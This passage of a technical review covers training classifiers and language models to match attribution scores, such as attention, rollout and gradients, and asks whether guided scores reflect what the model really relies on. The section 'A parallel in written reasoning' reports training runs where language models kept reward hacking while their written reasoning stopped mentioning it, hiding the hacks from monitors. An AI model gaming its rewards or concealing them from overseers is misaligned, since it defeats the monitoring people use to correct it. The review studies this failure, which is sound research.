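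Training only on edited inputs can hurt performance on unedited ones. Without the shortcut, training only on shuffled images lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50, because the network had never seen an intact X-ray. Adding edited texts to the originals is therefore safer than replacing the originals with them.

### Making the output stable instead of the score

If a feature is irrelevant, changing it should not change the answer. Heo and colleagues train on this directly. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, they minimise

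$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon\odot m),\,y\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary task loss. The second is the task loss after the most damaging change to the irrelevant features, with each feature changing by at most $\kappa$. Neither term uses attribution scores. The researchers approximate the maximum loss in the second term much as in R4, with random noise, a step-by-step search or interval arithmetic.

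On photographs of plant leaves, where the background indicates whether the leaf is diseased, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with the step-by-step search. The test replaced the backgrounds with a uniform colour, which favours a method that trains on altered backgrounds.

Their version of the decoy digits was harder because the decoy took up half the image. Worst-group accuracy was 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with the search and 95.8% with both. The gradients may explain why the two approaches complement each other. The gradient penalty made the network's response to the decoy tiny but also weakened its response to the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still about a quarter of the digit's. With the interval version of perturbation training, the decoy's gradient was far larger than with the gradient penalty, but only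 a twentieth of the digit's.

Perturbing inputs is not always better than constraining gradients. Ghitu and colleagues later found that worst-group accuracy on the leaves was 82.3% with their certified gradient penalty and 76.0% with Heo and colleagues' combination of interval training and a plain gradient penalty.

The maximum loss can be easier to find by editing the text than by moving an embedding in every direction. We can replace "Smith" with each name from a list and train on the version with the highest loss. With 50 names, this takes 50 forward passes and gives the exact maximum over the list. It also avoids the problem of noise averaging out across the 768 numbers of an embedding. But a review with two names has 2,500 combinations, so longer texts again need a search or a random sample.

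### Editing and constraining on the same data

Dembinsky and colleagues made the most direct comparison between edited inputs and constrained scores. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the clothing. Each of the ten types of clothing had its own shortcut: a coloured patch in the corner, a kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They also made a set without shortcuts.

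They applied the four VisFIS objectives separately and together to two architectures, a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer. The mask was the exact outline of the clothing. They then tested four things.

Robustness was measured as accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts. The sufficiency objective, which adds training on the clothing against a plain background, raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The two score constraints raised it by at most 1.6 points. The gains were largest for patches and for backgrounds that matched the clothing most often. No objective helped noticeably when the training data contained no shortcut.

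**Reliance** was the difference between accuracy on images with only the clothing and accuracy on images with only the shortcut:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}.$$

Sufficiency training shifted this most reliably towards the clothing, while the score constraints had smaller and less consistent effects. However, the measure favours sufficiency training, because its clothing-only images have the same plain background as the images used in that training. The drop in shortcut-only accuracy and the robustness results don't have this problem.

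Plausibility was the share of the total attribution score that fell on the clothing. On this measure the order reversed, and constraining the scores raised the share by up to 14 points on average. Training guided the input gradient, and the gains carried over well to integrated gradients and another gradient method. They were weaker for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which don't use gradients.

**Fidelity**, another word for faithfulness, was tested by erasing pixels in order of their scores. If the scores are faithful, erasing the highest-scoring pixels first should change the prediction early, and erasing the lowest-scoring first should change it late. At step $i$ of $n$, let $M_i$ be 1 if the prediction has survived the first procedure and 0 if not, and let $L_i$ be the same for the second. The measure is

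$$\sum_i w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3,$$

which gives most weight to the early steps. The results followed no general pattern. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, sufficiency improved robustness and reliance in the ResNet but lowered fidelity for all six attribution methods. This is less strange than it sounds. A network that looks only at a coloured patch is easy to explain faithfully, since erasing the patch changes its answer at once. High fidelity means that the scores describe the network well, even if the network uses the wrong evidence.

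The reported accuracy gains are probably somewhat too high. For the main results, Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the shifted test images, although an appendix describes tuning on the validation set. Someone training a real classifier would not have those test images. Picking the best of five values on the test set can also produce a small gain by chance, which matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8. All the objectives had the same advantage, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

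The tint is the important exception to the success of editing because it covers the clothing as well as the background, so cutting out the clothing leaves the shortcut in place. Sufficiency helped less with the tint, and the score constraints came closer to matching sufficiency but still did not do well. The pretrained transformer was more accurate to begin with and had less to gain, but the overall pattern was the same.

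We can remove a director's name from a review and leave the rest intact, but a formal writing style is spread throughout the text. Keeping only the words an annotator marked would remove some of that style, but it would also turn "never dull" into "dull" if the annotator marked only the second word.

### Deleting, swapping and pairing in text

A two-word classifier shows how the ways of editing text differ. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for "dull" and $-1$ for "gripping", and let $x_2$ be $+1$ for "Smith" and $-1$ for "Jones". The logit for "negative" is $s = a\,x_1 + b\,x_2$.

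If we delete the names from every training review, $x_2$ is always zero, so the task loss has no effect on $b$ and the weight stays at its initial value. In a pretrained model, that value could reflect an association between the name and bad films, which would then affect the prediction for any review that contains the name.

Swapping does better. We keep "Smith's new film is dull" and add "Jones's new film is dull", both labelled negative. The loss for the two is

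$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}\big) + \log\!\big(1+e^{-(a-b)}\big).$$

This sum is convex in $b$ and stays the same when $b$ changes sign, so for any $a$ it is lowest at exactly $b = 0$. The task loss therefore removes the shortcut by itself, without a $\lambda$ to balance two goals. With an explanation loss, the task loss kept pushing $b$ above zero.

A counterfactual pair keeps the name and changes the verdict. For example, "Smith's new film is dull" is labelled negative and "Smith's new film is gripping" is labelled positive. In this model the pair has the same loss as the swap, so it also leads to $b = 0$. The two may differ in larger models, because the swap teaches the classifier to ignore a change of name, while the counterfactual pair teaches it to respond to a change of verdict.

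Writing minimal pairs by hand is slow. *CoBA* (2025) describes how to automatically generate a looser version called counterbias text, which keeps the misleading words but has a different label and need not closely resemble the original. The method identifies the misleading words and the words that determine the label, and represents the text as short subject–relation–object statements. It alters these statements to change the label, then shuffles them and drops some to add variety.

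Swaps and pairs both use complete texts and test the model's output, so flat spots and logit shifts can't conceal a failure on those texts. The model can still rely on substitutes, though. If we swap only a director's surname, for example, the first name still predicts the label.

Editing inputs clearly won in the image experiments, but not in the direct comparisons on text, which come mostly from the work on identity words. On Gab posts, Kennedy and colleagues' penalty matched deletion on false positives and missed less hate speech. Wang and colleagues' swapped copies greatly reduced reliance on racial terms but widened the gap in missed abuse. In Decoy IMDB, the most successful method both swapped words and penalised gradients, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

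Editing a comment can change its meaning, whereas changing the background in the image experiments leaves the clothing the same. Deleting "muslim" can remove the target of an insult, and replacing it with another group can produce a sentence that nobody would write. The original label may then be wrong for the edited comment.

Counterfactual pairs have an advantage when nobody can isolate the shortcut. For example, if formal style predicts a review's verdict, we can make the style useless as a clue by adding formal reviews with the opposite verdict. We don't need to mark which words carry the style, whereas removing it would require rewriting each review without changing its verdict.

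## Cross-checks: does the model rely on the words or only appear to?

Editing a text shows whether a classifier relies on a word, but only if you know which word to edit. Benchmark studies usually don't have a particular word to suspect, like "Smith". Their rationales mark the words a classifier should use, and every other word counts as unwanted. A second attribution method can check all the words at once. If training on attention makes a classifier rely more on the marked words, methods that played no part in the training should also give those words higher scores. Ferreira and colleagues built their study around such held-out attributions.

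They used the same kind of model (BigBird) and the same film-review sentences (SST) as ER-Test, but trained each version with 15 random seeds instead of three. The guided attribution was last-layer attention, attention rollout or Input×Gradient. They then judged every model with all three of these, and with two methods that take too much time and memory to train on:

- **ALTI** estimates how much each position contributes to the vectors that a layer's attention produces. It takes account of the vectors as well as the attention weights, and combines the layers in much the same way as rollout.
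- **DecompX** splits every vector inside the model into one part per input word and carries the parts through all the layers. It also covers the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately and which ALTI leaves out. One version stops at the summary token's final vector. The other continues through the classification head, which turns this vector into logits.

Plausibility was measured by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked word in the same text.

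### What guiding attention changed

The figures below are average plausibility, in per cent, on held-out SST sentences, with the guided attribution in bold. "Joint" means training with a fixed weight on the explanation loss, and "ceiling" means the constrained training described earlier.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input×Gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
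| Task loss only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Joint, Input×Gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Ceiling, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Ceiling, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
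| Ceiling, Input×Gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Joint training on attention raised the plausibility of attention from 35.6% to 78.6%. The plausibility of DecompX with the classification head went from 58.5% to 58.4%, and that of rollout and Input×Gradient hardly changed either. Anyone who looked only at attention would conclude that the classifier had learned to use the right words, but the other methods don't support that conclusion.

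The average could stay the same even if individual words' scores changed, so Ferreira and colleagues also compared rankings text by text. For each text, they used the same method to rank the words for an ordinary model and an attention-guided one, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. They did the same for pairs of ordinary models that differed only in random seed. Except when the ranking method was attention itself, a guided model agreed with an ordinary one about as well as two ordinary models agreed with each other. Judging by the held-out methods, then, the guided classifier did not rely more on the marked words or switch to different unmarked ones.

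Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility layer by layer and found that attention guidance had improved it only in the top layer, the one the loss covered. This fits the theory, because lower layers can copy information from unmarked words to marked positions before the top layer attends to them. They call the result "hacking" the explanation loss, a term from research on systems that earn a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The term doesn't imply any intention to deceive, since gradient descent makes whatever weight changes lower the loss, and changing one layer's attention is enough.

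ALTI is a partial exception, since it rose from 59.0% to 64.5%, which Ferreira and colleagues consider a small effect. ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention weights, so its score could rise a little even if nothing changed in the layers below. That can't be the whole explanation, because rollout includes the same weights and stayed at 27.9%.

### Better accuracy for other reasons

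Joint training did improve results on unseen datasets. These are average F1 scores in per cent, with standard deviations for Movies.

| Training | SST test | Movies | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 94.4 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 83.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 84.2 |
| Joint, Input×Gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 84.3 |
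| Ceiling, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 90.7 | 94.5 | 83.4 |
| Ceiling, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 89.2 | 92.4 | 81.4 |
| Ceiling, Input×Gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 80.0 |

Much of the gain comes from avoiding bad runs. A few ordinary models did poorly on Movies and pulled the average down, and this happened less often with joint training. The standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points with attention guidance. Even with 15 seeds, the average gain of 2.1 points on Movies could be due to chance (Welch's t-test, p ≈ 0.12). The gain on Yelp is smaller but clearer (p ≈ 0.03).

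Rollout provides the best evidence that these gains don't depend on the marked words. Guiding rollout raised F1 on Movies by 1.7 points, nearly as much as guiding attention, but it barely changed any attribution score, including rollout's own. Something other than greater reliance on words like "dull" must therefore have stabilised those runs.

Differences in training settings could account for some of the stability. Ferreira and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the ordinary models had a learning rate 1.5 times that of the attention-guided models and trained for up to 25 passes through the data, compared with up to 15 for the rollout-guided models. The explanation loss also influenced which saved version of each joint model the researchers kept. A fairer control would train ordinary models with the same settings as the guided ones.

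### Forcing the explanation loss down

The runs with a ceiling, which bring the explanation loss close to its minimum, separate local from global guidance.

Guiding attention raised the guided score further, to 87.6%, but still didn't improve DecompX. Guiding rollout changed the scores of every held-out method. DecompX rose from 57.5% to 81.3% without the classification head and from 58.5% to 76.9% with it, and plausibility improved throughout the layers instead of only at the top.

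Ferreira and colleagues explain the difference with the gradient of the loss. Write the rollout scores at layer $l$ as a function $\rho$ of that layer's vectors $h^l$, the vectors $h^{l-1}$ below, and the rollout scores already computed for the layer below:

$$a_l = \rho(h^l, h^{l-1}; a_{l-1}).$$

The chain rule then gives three terms for the effect of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial a_l}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial h^l}\frac{\partial h^l}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial h^{l-1}}\frac{\partial h^{l-1}}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial a_{l-1}}\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}.$$

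Last-layer attention has only the first two terms. Training on it can still change the lower layers, but only through their effect on the vectors from which the top layer computes its weights. With the third term, training also acts directly on how the layer below mixes words. That layer's scores have their own third term, and so on down to the input.

With rollout, the change in reliance came with a drop in F1 of 3.3 points on SST and 1.5 to 2.5 points on the four unseen datasets. Getting rid of harmful shortcuts should instead have raised F1 on the unseen datasets. The larger drop on SST is still compatible with some success, because a classifier that had given up shortcuts peculiar to SST would also lose more there than elsewhere.

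One possible reason is that the rationales leave out words the classifier needs. The SST rationales come from converting people's ratings of individual phrases into marked words, and rollout's target for every unmarked word is zero. If "never" is unmarked in "never dull", a classifier that meets the target has trouble using that word.

Input×Gradient did much worse, cutting F1 on Movies from 91.0% to 75.8%. Difficult optimisation explains this drop at least as well as too much reliance on the marked words does. Training was unstable. Only about one run in three got both the task loss and the explanation loss low, and Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra models to report 15. DecompX with the head also rose only to 61.3% in these models, far less than with rollout, yet their F1 fell far more.

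The changes in attribution were smaller on other data. Ferreira and colleagues marked the words in 50 short Yelp reviews, correcting a language model's suggestions by hand. On these reviews, rollout with a ceiling raised the score of DecompX without the head from 60.3% to 67.9%, a third of the gain on SST. On Movies, attention with a ceiling had a plausibility of 68.8%, slightly below the 70.0% of ordinary models. A guided score that is excellent on the training domain may therefore be no better than usual on other data.

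### Plausibility as a guide to accuracy

In plots of their training runs, Ferreira and colleagues found no clear relation between a run's F1 on Movies and either its F1 on SST or its plausibility on SST, measured with DecompX. A clear relation with plausibility would have let developers choose between runs without having any of the new data. A model's plausibility on Movies or the Yelp reviews, measured with Input×Gradient, also did not predict its F1 on the same reviews. If relying on the marked words helped a classifier on new data, models with more plausible scores should have done better there than otherwise similar models.

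This is weaker evidence because runs of the same kind differ little in plausibility. Across the 15 ordinary models, DecompX plausibility on SST had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Even if relying on the words did affect accuracy, the effect would be hard to detect over such a narrow range. The runs with a ceiling are more informative because the differences are large. In those runs, the models with the most plausible scores did worse on unseen data than ordinary models.

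### How far to trust the held-out scores

The study covers one task, sentiment classification, and one fairly small pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but when Stacey and colleagues supervised attention on sentence pairs, attention also changed in the layer below the supervised one. The task, the model and the choice of heads may therefore influence how much of the network an attention loss affects.

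The held-out methods are imperfect too. Ferreira and colleagues checked them only on ordinary models, using versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and found that DecompX and ALTI did best. But a method can lose accuracy on a model whose internal workings have changed. Ferreira and colleagues also took absolute values of the signed scores, so a marked word counts as important whether it supports the classifier's answer or opposes it. Neither DecompX nor ALTI could process the long texts in Movies, where the differences in F1 were largest.

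Plausibility is also an imprecise measure of whether a classifier uses a particular shortcut. The classifier in the earlier example gave "Smith" a score of 0.30, "slow" 0.20, "dull" 0.50 and the other three words zero. The marked word has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of a marked and an unmarked word, so the plausibility is 87.5%. That is about the same as for attention with a ceiling, although "Smith" has nearly a third of the total score.

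A single shortcut word lowers plausibility even less in longer sentences. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports that the marked words make up 46% of the tokens in SST, so a sentence of 25 tokens would have about 13 or 14 unmarked ones. If "Smith" had the highest score and the other words were ranked perfectly, plausibility would still be about 93%. So even the rollout-guided models, with a DecompX plausibility of 81.3%, could be relying heavily on one unwanted word per sentence.

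Labels aren't necessary for high plausibility either. Ferreira and colleagues trained some models on the rollout loss alone, without training them to classify. DecompX without the head gave these models a plausibility of 83.3%, higher than that of any working classifier. The method tracks which words reach the summary token's vector, and a network can learn to pass on emotional words without learning what they imply about the film.

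The study doesn't test the guided models' behaviour directly, for example by deleting or replacing words. Its conclusion about attention therefore rests on the agreement of several methods that weren't used in training. That agreement is strong evidence that attention guidance alone doesn't change a model's reliance on words as much as people hope, because it would take a coincidence for rollout, Input×Gradient and DecompX all to miss a large change. It is weaker evidence of how much reliance changed in the rollout-guided models.

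### When the score becomes the target

Attribution scores measure how much a model relies on each word, and an explanation loss makes them a training target. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it, so after training the scores may no longer reflect what the model relies on.

Suppose half of all ordinary classifiers rely on the name "Smith". Attention gives the name a high score in 80% of the classifiers that rely on it and in 10% of those that don't. A low score is then evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on the name, since only 18% of classifiers with a low score do. Now suppose that training on attention gives every classifier a low score without changing what any of them relies on. The chance that a classifier with a low score relies on "Smith" is then back to 50%. The training might instead have stopped every classifier from relying on the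 name, but the scores would be the same, so only another measurement can distinguish the two cases.

Guided scores can improve for reasons that have even less to do with human judgement. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares three ways to make attention more plausible: supervising it with human annotations, supervising it with a heuristic, and encouraging it to concentrate on fewer words. All three worked to some degree, including the last, which uses no information about which words people would choose. Some instructions to annotators may also have made classification worse.

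Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, review earlier work showing that people can change attribution scores without changing a model's predictions. Their own experiments show that the same is true of scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual tests of faithfulness. Both tests run the model on texts with words missing. These texts look unlike ordinary reviews, so a model can respond differently to them while treating complete texts as before.

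On Movies, Hsia and colleagues raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing F1 (92.4%) or the explanations of complete reviews. Even randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without such treatment. They also used explanations that merely encode the predicted label to get the best possible results on a newer set of measures designed to catch such explanations.

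These were deliberate attempts to raise the scores, and ordinary training wouldn't necessarily find the same solution. But some methods train on deletion tests. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's extractor has loss terms for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so its good results on those tests partly reflect that training. Deletion tests are therefore not an independent check on models trained this way, as they are on models trained with attention.

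### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

When an explanation loss lowers the score of "Smith", the classifier may have stopped using the director to classify films. It may also still rely on the name as before, while the guided attribution no longer reflects this. Or it may have switched to another sign of the same director, such as his first name. These outcomes can also combine, for instance if half of the reliance disappears and the rest moves elsewhere.

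| Measurement | Behaviour changes | Reliance is hidden from the method | Reliance moves to other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided score of "Smith" | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Held-out score of "Smith" | Falls | Stays high, if the held-out method is faithful | Falls |
| Effect of replacing "Smith" with "Jones" | Falls | Stays large | Falls |
| Extra errors on favourable reviews of Smith's films | Fall | Remain | Remain |

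Replacing the name reveals hidden reliance on it, as long as the new name sounds equally natural in the sentence. But this test can't show whether the classifier has really changed its behaviour or only switched to other words. That requires real reviews for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the classifier makes more mistakes on favourable reviews of Smith's films than on favourable reviews of other directors' films, it is still using something about him. We can then use held-out scores to choose which words to test next, since the substitutes' scores should have risen. Dembinsky and colleagues could test the shortcut directly because they had planted it.

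A different test suits rationales that mark the right words without naming a shortcut. Let $R$ be the words that people marked in a text $x$ with the correct label $y$. Let $p$ be the ordinary model's probability and $p'$ the guided model's. The change in reliance on the marked words is

$$\Delta = \big[p'(y\mid x) - p'(y\mid x_{\setminus R})\big] - \big[p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid x_{\setminus R})\big].$$

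This is the change in comprehensiveness, but with the human rationale removed instead of each model's own highest-scoring words. Both models lose the same words, so the result doesn't depend on an attribution method. If $\Delta$ is near zero while the guided scores have become much more plausible, the loss has mostly changed the scores. The way the words are removed may not matter much, since *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found similar results from deleting and masking words in a related test that removed everything except the rationale.

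By these standards, joint training on attention looks like hidden reliance, since the held-out rankings would have changed if the reliance had moved to other words. But Wang and colleagues' results on racial terms show that an explanation loss can also change behaviour. Because the result varies by case, a guided score alone can't show whether the model relies on the words.

### A parallel in written reasoning

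Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns a good grade without doing the task properly. This check can also fail once training optimises the reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning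 caused the drop.

If hacks increased by 26%, in line with the features that indicate them, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, far less than 61%, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement even though hacks had increased.

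Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi reports that OpenAI had earlier found the same pattern, in which models kept hacking but stopped revealing it in their reasoning once that reasoning was put under enough pressure. The post argues that developers should never train on the signal they use for monitoring.

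Training on written reasoning resembles training on attribution scores in that the loss acts on a sign of the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. But the model generates its written reasoning, and no formula fixes what that text must contain, so it can leave out a hack. An attribution score is calculated from the model's weights and the input, so it can mislead only if the calculation misses part of what drives the output. The calculation misses nothing in a linear classifier, but there is no equivalent guarantee for written reasoning.

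The effects on behaviour also differed. Hacking increased in Google's run, whereas attention guidance left the held-out scores roughly unchanged. Google also put pressure on the reasoning by accident and could avoid doing so again. Explanation regularisation applies pressure to the scores on purpose, because it changes behaviour through them. Its developers therefore can't follow the advice to leave the signal alone, but they can keep other signals out of the training.

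### Scores that are harder to satisfy falsely

Defenders of explanation regularisation can reply that last-layer attention is a poor target. A global score leaves fewer places for unwanted computation, and a robust one, such as the R4 penalty on the largest nearby gradient, leaves fewer inputs where the gradient is small but rises close by. The rollout results and the R4 results on Decoy IMDB both support this. Forcing the rollout score down to its target changed the scores from every held-out method.

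However, being global is not enough by itself. Input×Gradient is also global, but training on it with a ceiling raised its own plausibility by 31 points and DecompX's by only 3 with the head and 7 without it. For rollout, the gains were 61, 18 and 24 points. Either Input×Gradient is easier to satisfy without changing which words the model relies on, or the unstable training prevented a clearer result. Some of rollout's apparent success with ALTI may also come from the fact that both multiply contributions through the layers. DecompX is the better check because it doesn't combine layers this way.

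When a score is hard for a model to satisfy without relying on the words, it can be hard to satisfy at all. Rollout's plausibility rose by less than one point in joint training, and using a ceiling to force it higher lowered F1. To find a better balance, Ferreira and colleagues suggest learning which layers and heads to regularise, or letting the model select which rationales to use in training.

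They also propose training on efficient versions of more informative global methods, which until now have been used only for analysis. This might make it much harder for a model to score well without actually relying on the words. But if developers trained on DecompX scores, DecompX's agreement with the human rationales would no longer be independent evidence, and the cross-check would need another method. Name swaps have the same problem if swapped reviews are added to the training data, but developers can easily avoid it by reserving some names only for testing.

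## Attribution scores in the training of generative language models

Nearly all the trials described so far used small classifiers. Even Pythia and GPT-Neo, which can write text, only chose labels in the benchmark tests. A model that writes its answers has no single output to explain, so researchers must first decide which part of the answer the scores should cover before they can apply explanation regularisation.

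### Choosing what to explain

A generative model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. The log-probability of a response $y$ with $m$ tokens is therefore a sum:

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each token that the model generates has its own attribution scores over the prompt. Suppose someone asks whether to see Smith's new film and pastes in a review that calls it dull, and the model writes "No, the plot drags". An explanation loss could penalise the score of "Smith" for the token "No", for a phrase or for the whole response.

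*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by comparing the probability of the whole response with and without the information from that token. Because the score covers the whole response, opposite effects on different words can cancel out. If "Smith" adds 2 to the log-probability of "No" and subtracts 2 from that of "drags", its score is zero.

Explaining one token avoids this. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines tokens that a model gets wrong, and finds that masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens is enough, on average, to change the wrong token. It suggests using such scores in training but doesn't test this.

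The choice of token matters because influence can pass through the response itself. Once the model has written "No", the rest may follow without any further use of the name. The score of "Smith" for "drags" could then be zero even though the name decided the answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this problem in models that answer questions about images. They estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later one, put these numbers in a matrix $\widehat W$, and add up all the indirect paths:

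$$R = \gamma\widehat W + \gamma^2\widehat W^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I.$$

The term $\widehat W^2$ covers paths with one token in between, $\widehat W^3$ covers paths with two, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. In the paper's illustration, a police officer's cap was important evidence. It ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contributions, 51st by the strongest single path, and 2nd by all paths together.

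### Time and memory

A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500 produce 500,000 scores. One backward pass scores every prompt token for one output, so explaining each answer token separately takes 500 backward passes, while explaining the response as a whole takes one. With occlusion, the number of passes depends on the prompt's length instead. Masking one prompt token and rerunning the model on the same answer shows the effect on all 500 answer tokens. The full set of scores therefore takes about 1,000 forward passes, but suppressing only "Smith" takes one.

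Computing attention weights requires no extra passes, but fast attention code often doesn't return them. This code processes the text in blocks and discards the weights because storing them takes so much memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a text of 4,096 tokens has about 17 billion attention weights, or 34 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An attention loss on all of them requires either slower code that keeps the weights or specially written code.

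### Faithfulness losses up to Llama-2-7B

Earlier work trained larger models on their explanations without telling them which words to use. *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) trained ELECTRA, GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on sentiment, sentence-pair and question-answering tasks, treating all three as classification. Its scores combine attention from all layers and heads using trainable weights.

Their losses use the tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let $T$ be the model's own highest-scoring words and $p$ the probability of the predicted label. The two losses are equivalent to

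$$\max\!\left(0,\ \mu - \log\frac{p(x)}{p(x_{\setminus T})}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\!\left(0,\ \mu - \log\frac{p(T)}{p(x)}\right).$$

They set $\mu = 1$ for comprehensiveness, so this loss is zero once deleting the top words divides the probability by at least 2.7. For sufficiency they used $\mu = 0.1$, which requires the top words alone to give a probability about 10% higher than the full text does.

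For Llama-2 on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.13 with ordinary last-layer attention, 0.18 with LIME and 0.33 with attention trained on this measure. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.11, 0.10 and 0.02, in the same order. The comparison favours the trained attention because the other methods were not trained on the deletion tests used to evaluate them. The cut-off that selects the top words has no useful gradient, so the losses may have changed how the model responds to missing words more than which words score highest.

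Comprehensiveness training lowered ELECTRA's accuracy from 95.4% to 93.1% on film reviews and from 91.2% to 87.5% on sentence pairs. Sufficiency training lowered it by less than one percentage point on every task.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness by two conditions that training can aim for. The scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and training must have included inputs altered in that way. Xie and colleagues' losses move a model towards both. But a model can meet both conditions and still rely on "Smith", as long as the name gets a high score.

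### Guiding attention in models that write

Few studies directly test explanation regularisation in generative models. The closest is *CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which trained TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B to put more attention on words that determine the answer. People mark these words in a few examples, and another language model follows the examples to mark the rest of the training data.

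The loss uses attention averaged over all layers and heads. For each position $i$ where the next token has marked causes, $C_i$ is the average attention on the marked tokens and $N_i$ is the average on all others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\ \alpha - \frac{C_i}{N_i}\right).$$

In one set of tests, Han and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.3. Even the highest value lets a marked word receive less than a third of the average attention on other tokens. This requirement is weaker than it seems, but models put a lot of attention on tokens with little meaning, which raises $N_i$. The loss therefore keeps attention on the marked words from falling too low without making them dominate. Its weight also shrinks by a factor of 2.7 with each pass through the data.

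Han and colleagues tested this with a planted shortcut. The model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from a list of attributes. Some attributes determine the risk, while others only vary in proportion to those, as clothing size does with body weight. The shifted test set breaks this link. The table gives the percentage accuracy on that test set without and with the attention loss. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

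| Model | Small training set | Medium | Large | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, all weights | 53.5 → 63.8 | 60.8 → 66.3 | 65.3 → 77.0 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| Qwen, all weights | 53.5 → 62.5 | 79.0 → 79.0 | 79.8 → 83.3 | 25.4 → 55.9 |
| Llama, LoRA | 86.3 → 89.0 | 64.5 → 90.5 | 88.3 → 89.3 | 49.6 → 58.5 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which include the LoRA versions of the two smaller models, and fell in none. The average gain was 7.6 points on the shifted test and 4.0 points on the ordinary one, so the models probably improved partly by relying less on the shortcut, not only by learning the task better.

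Llama's 26-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the 64.5% from ordinary training may just be a bad run. Ordinary training reached 86.3% with less data and 88.3% with more. Without the two largest gains, the average gain on the shifted test is 5.3 points.

The study also lacks the checks that mattered most for classifiers. Its main ablations vary $\alpha$, the weight of the loss and the model that marks the words, but don't replace the marked words with random ones. Han and colleagues use attention maps to show that the model now focuses on the right attributes, but attention is also the kind of score they trained on. Llama has over a thousand attention heads, and the average score could rise because of heads that hardly affect the answer.

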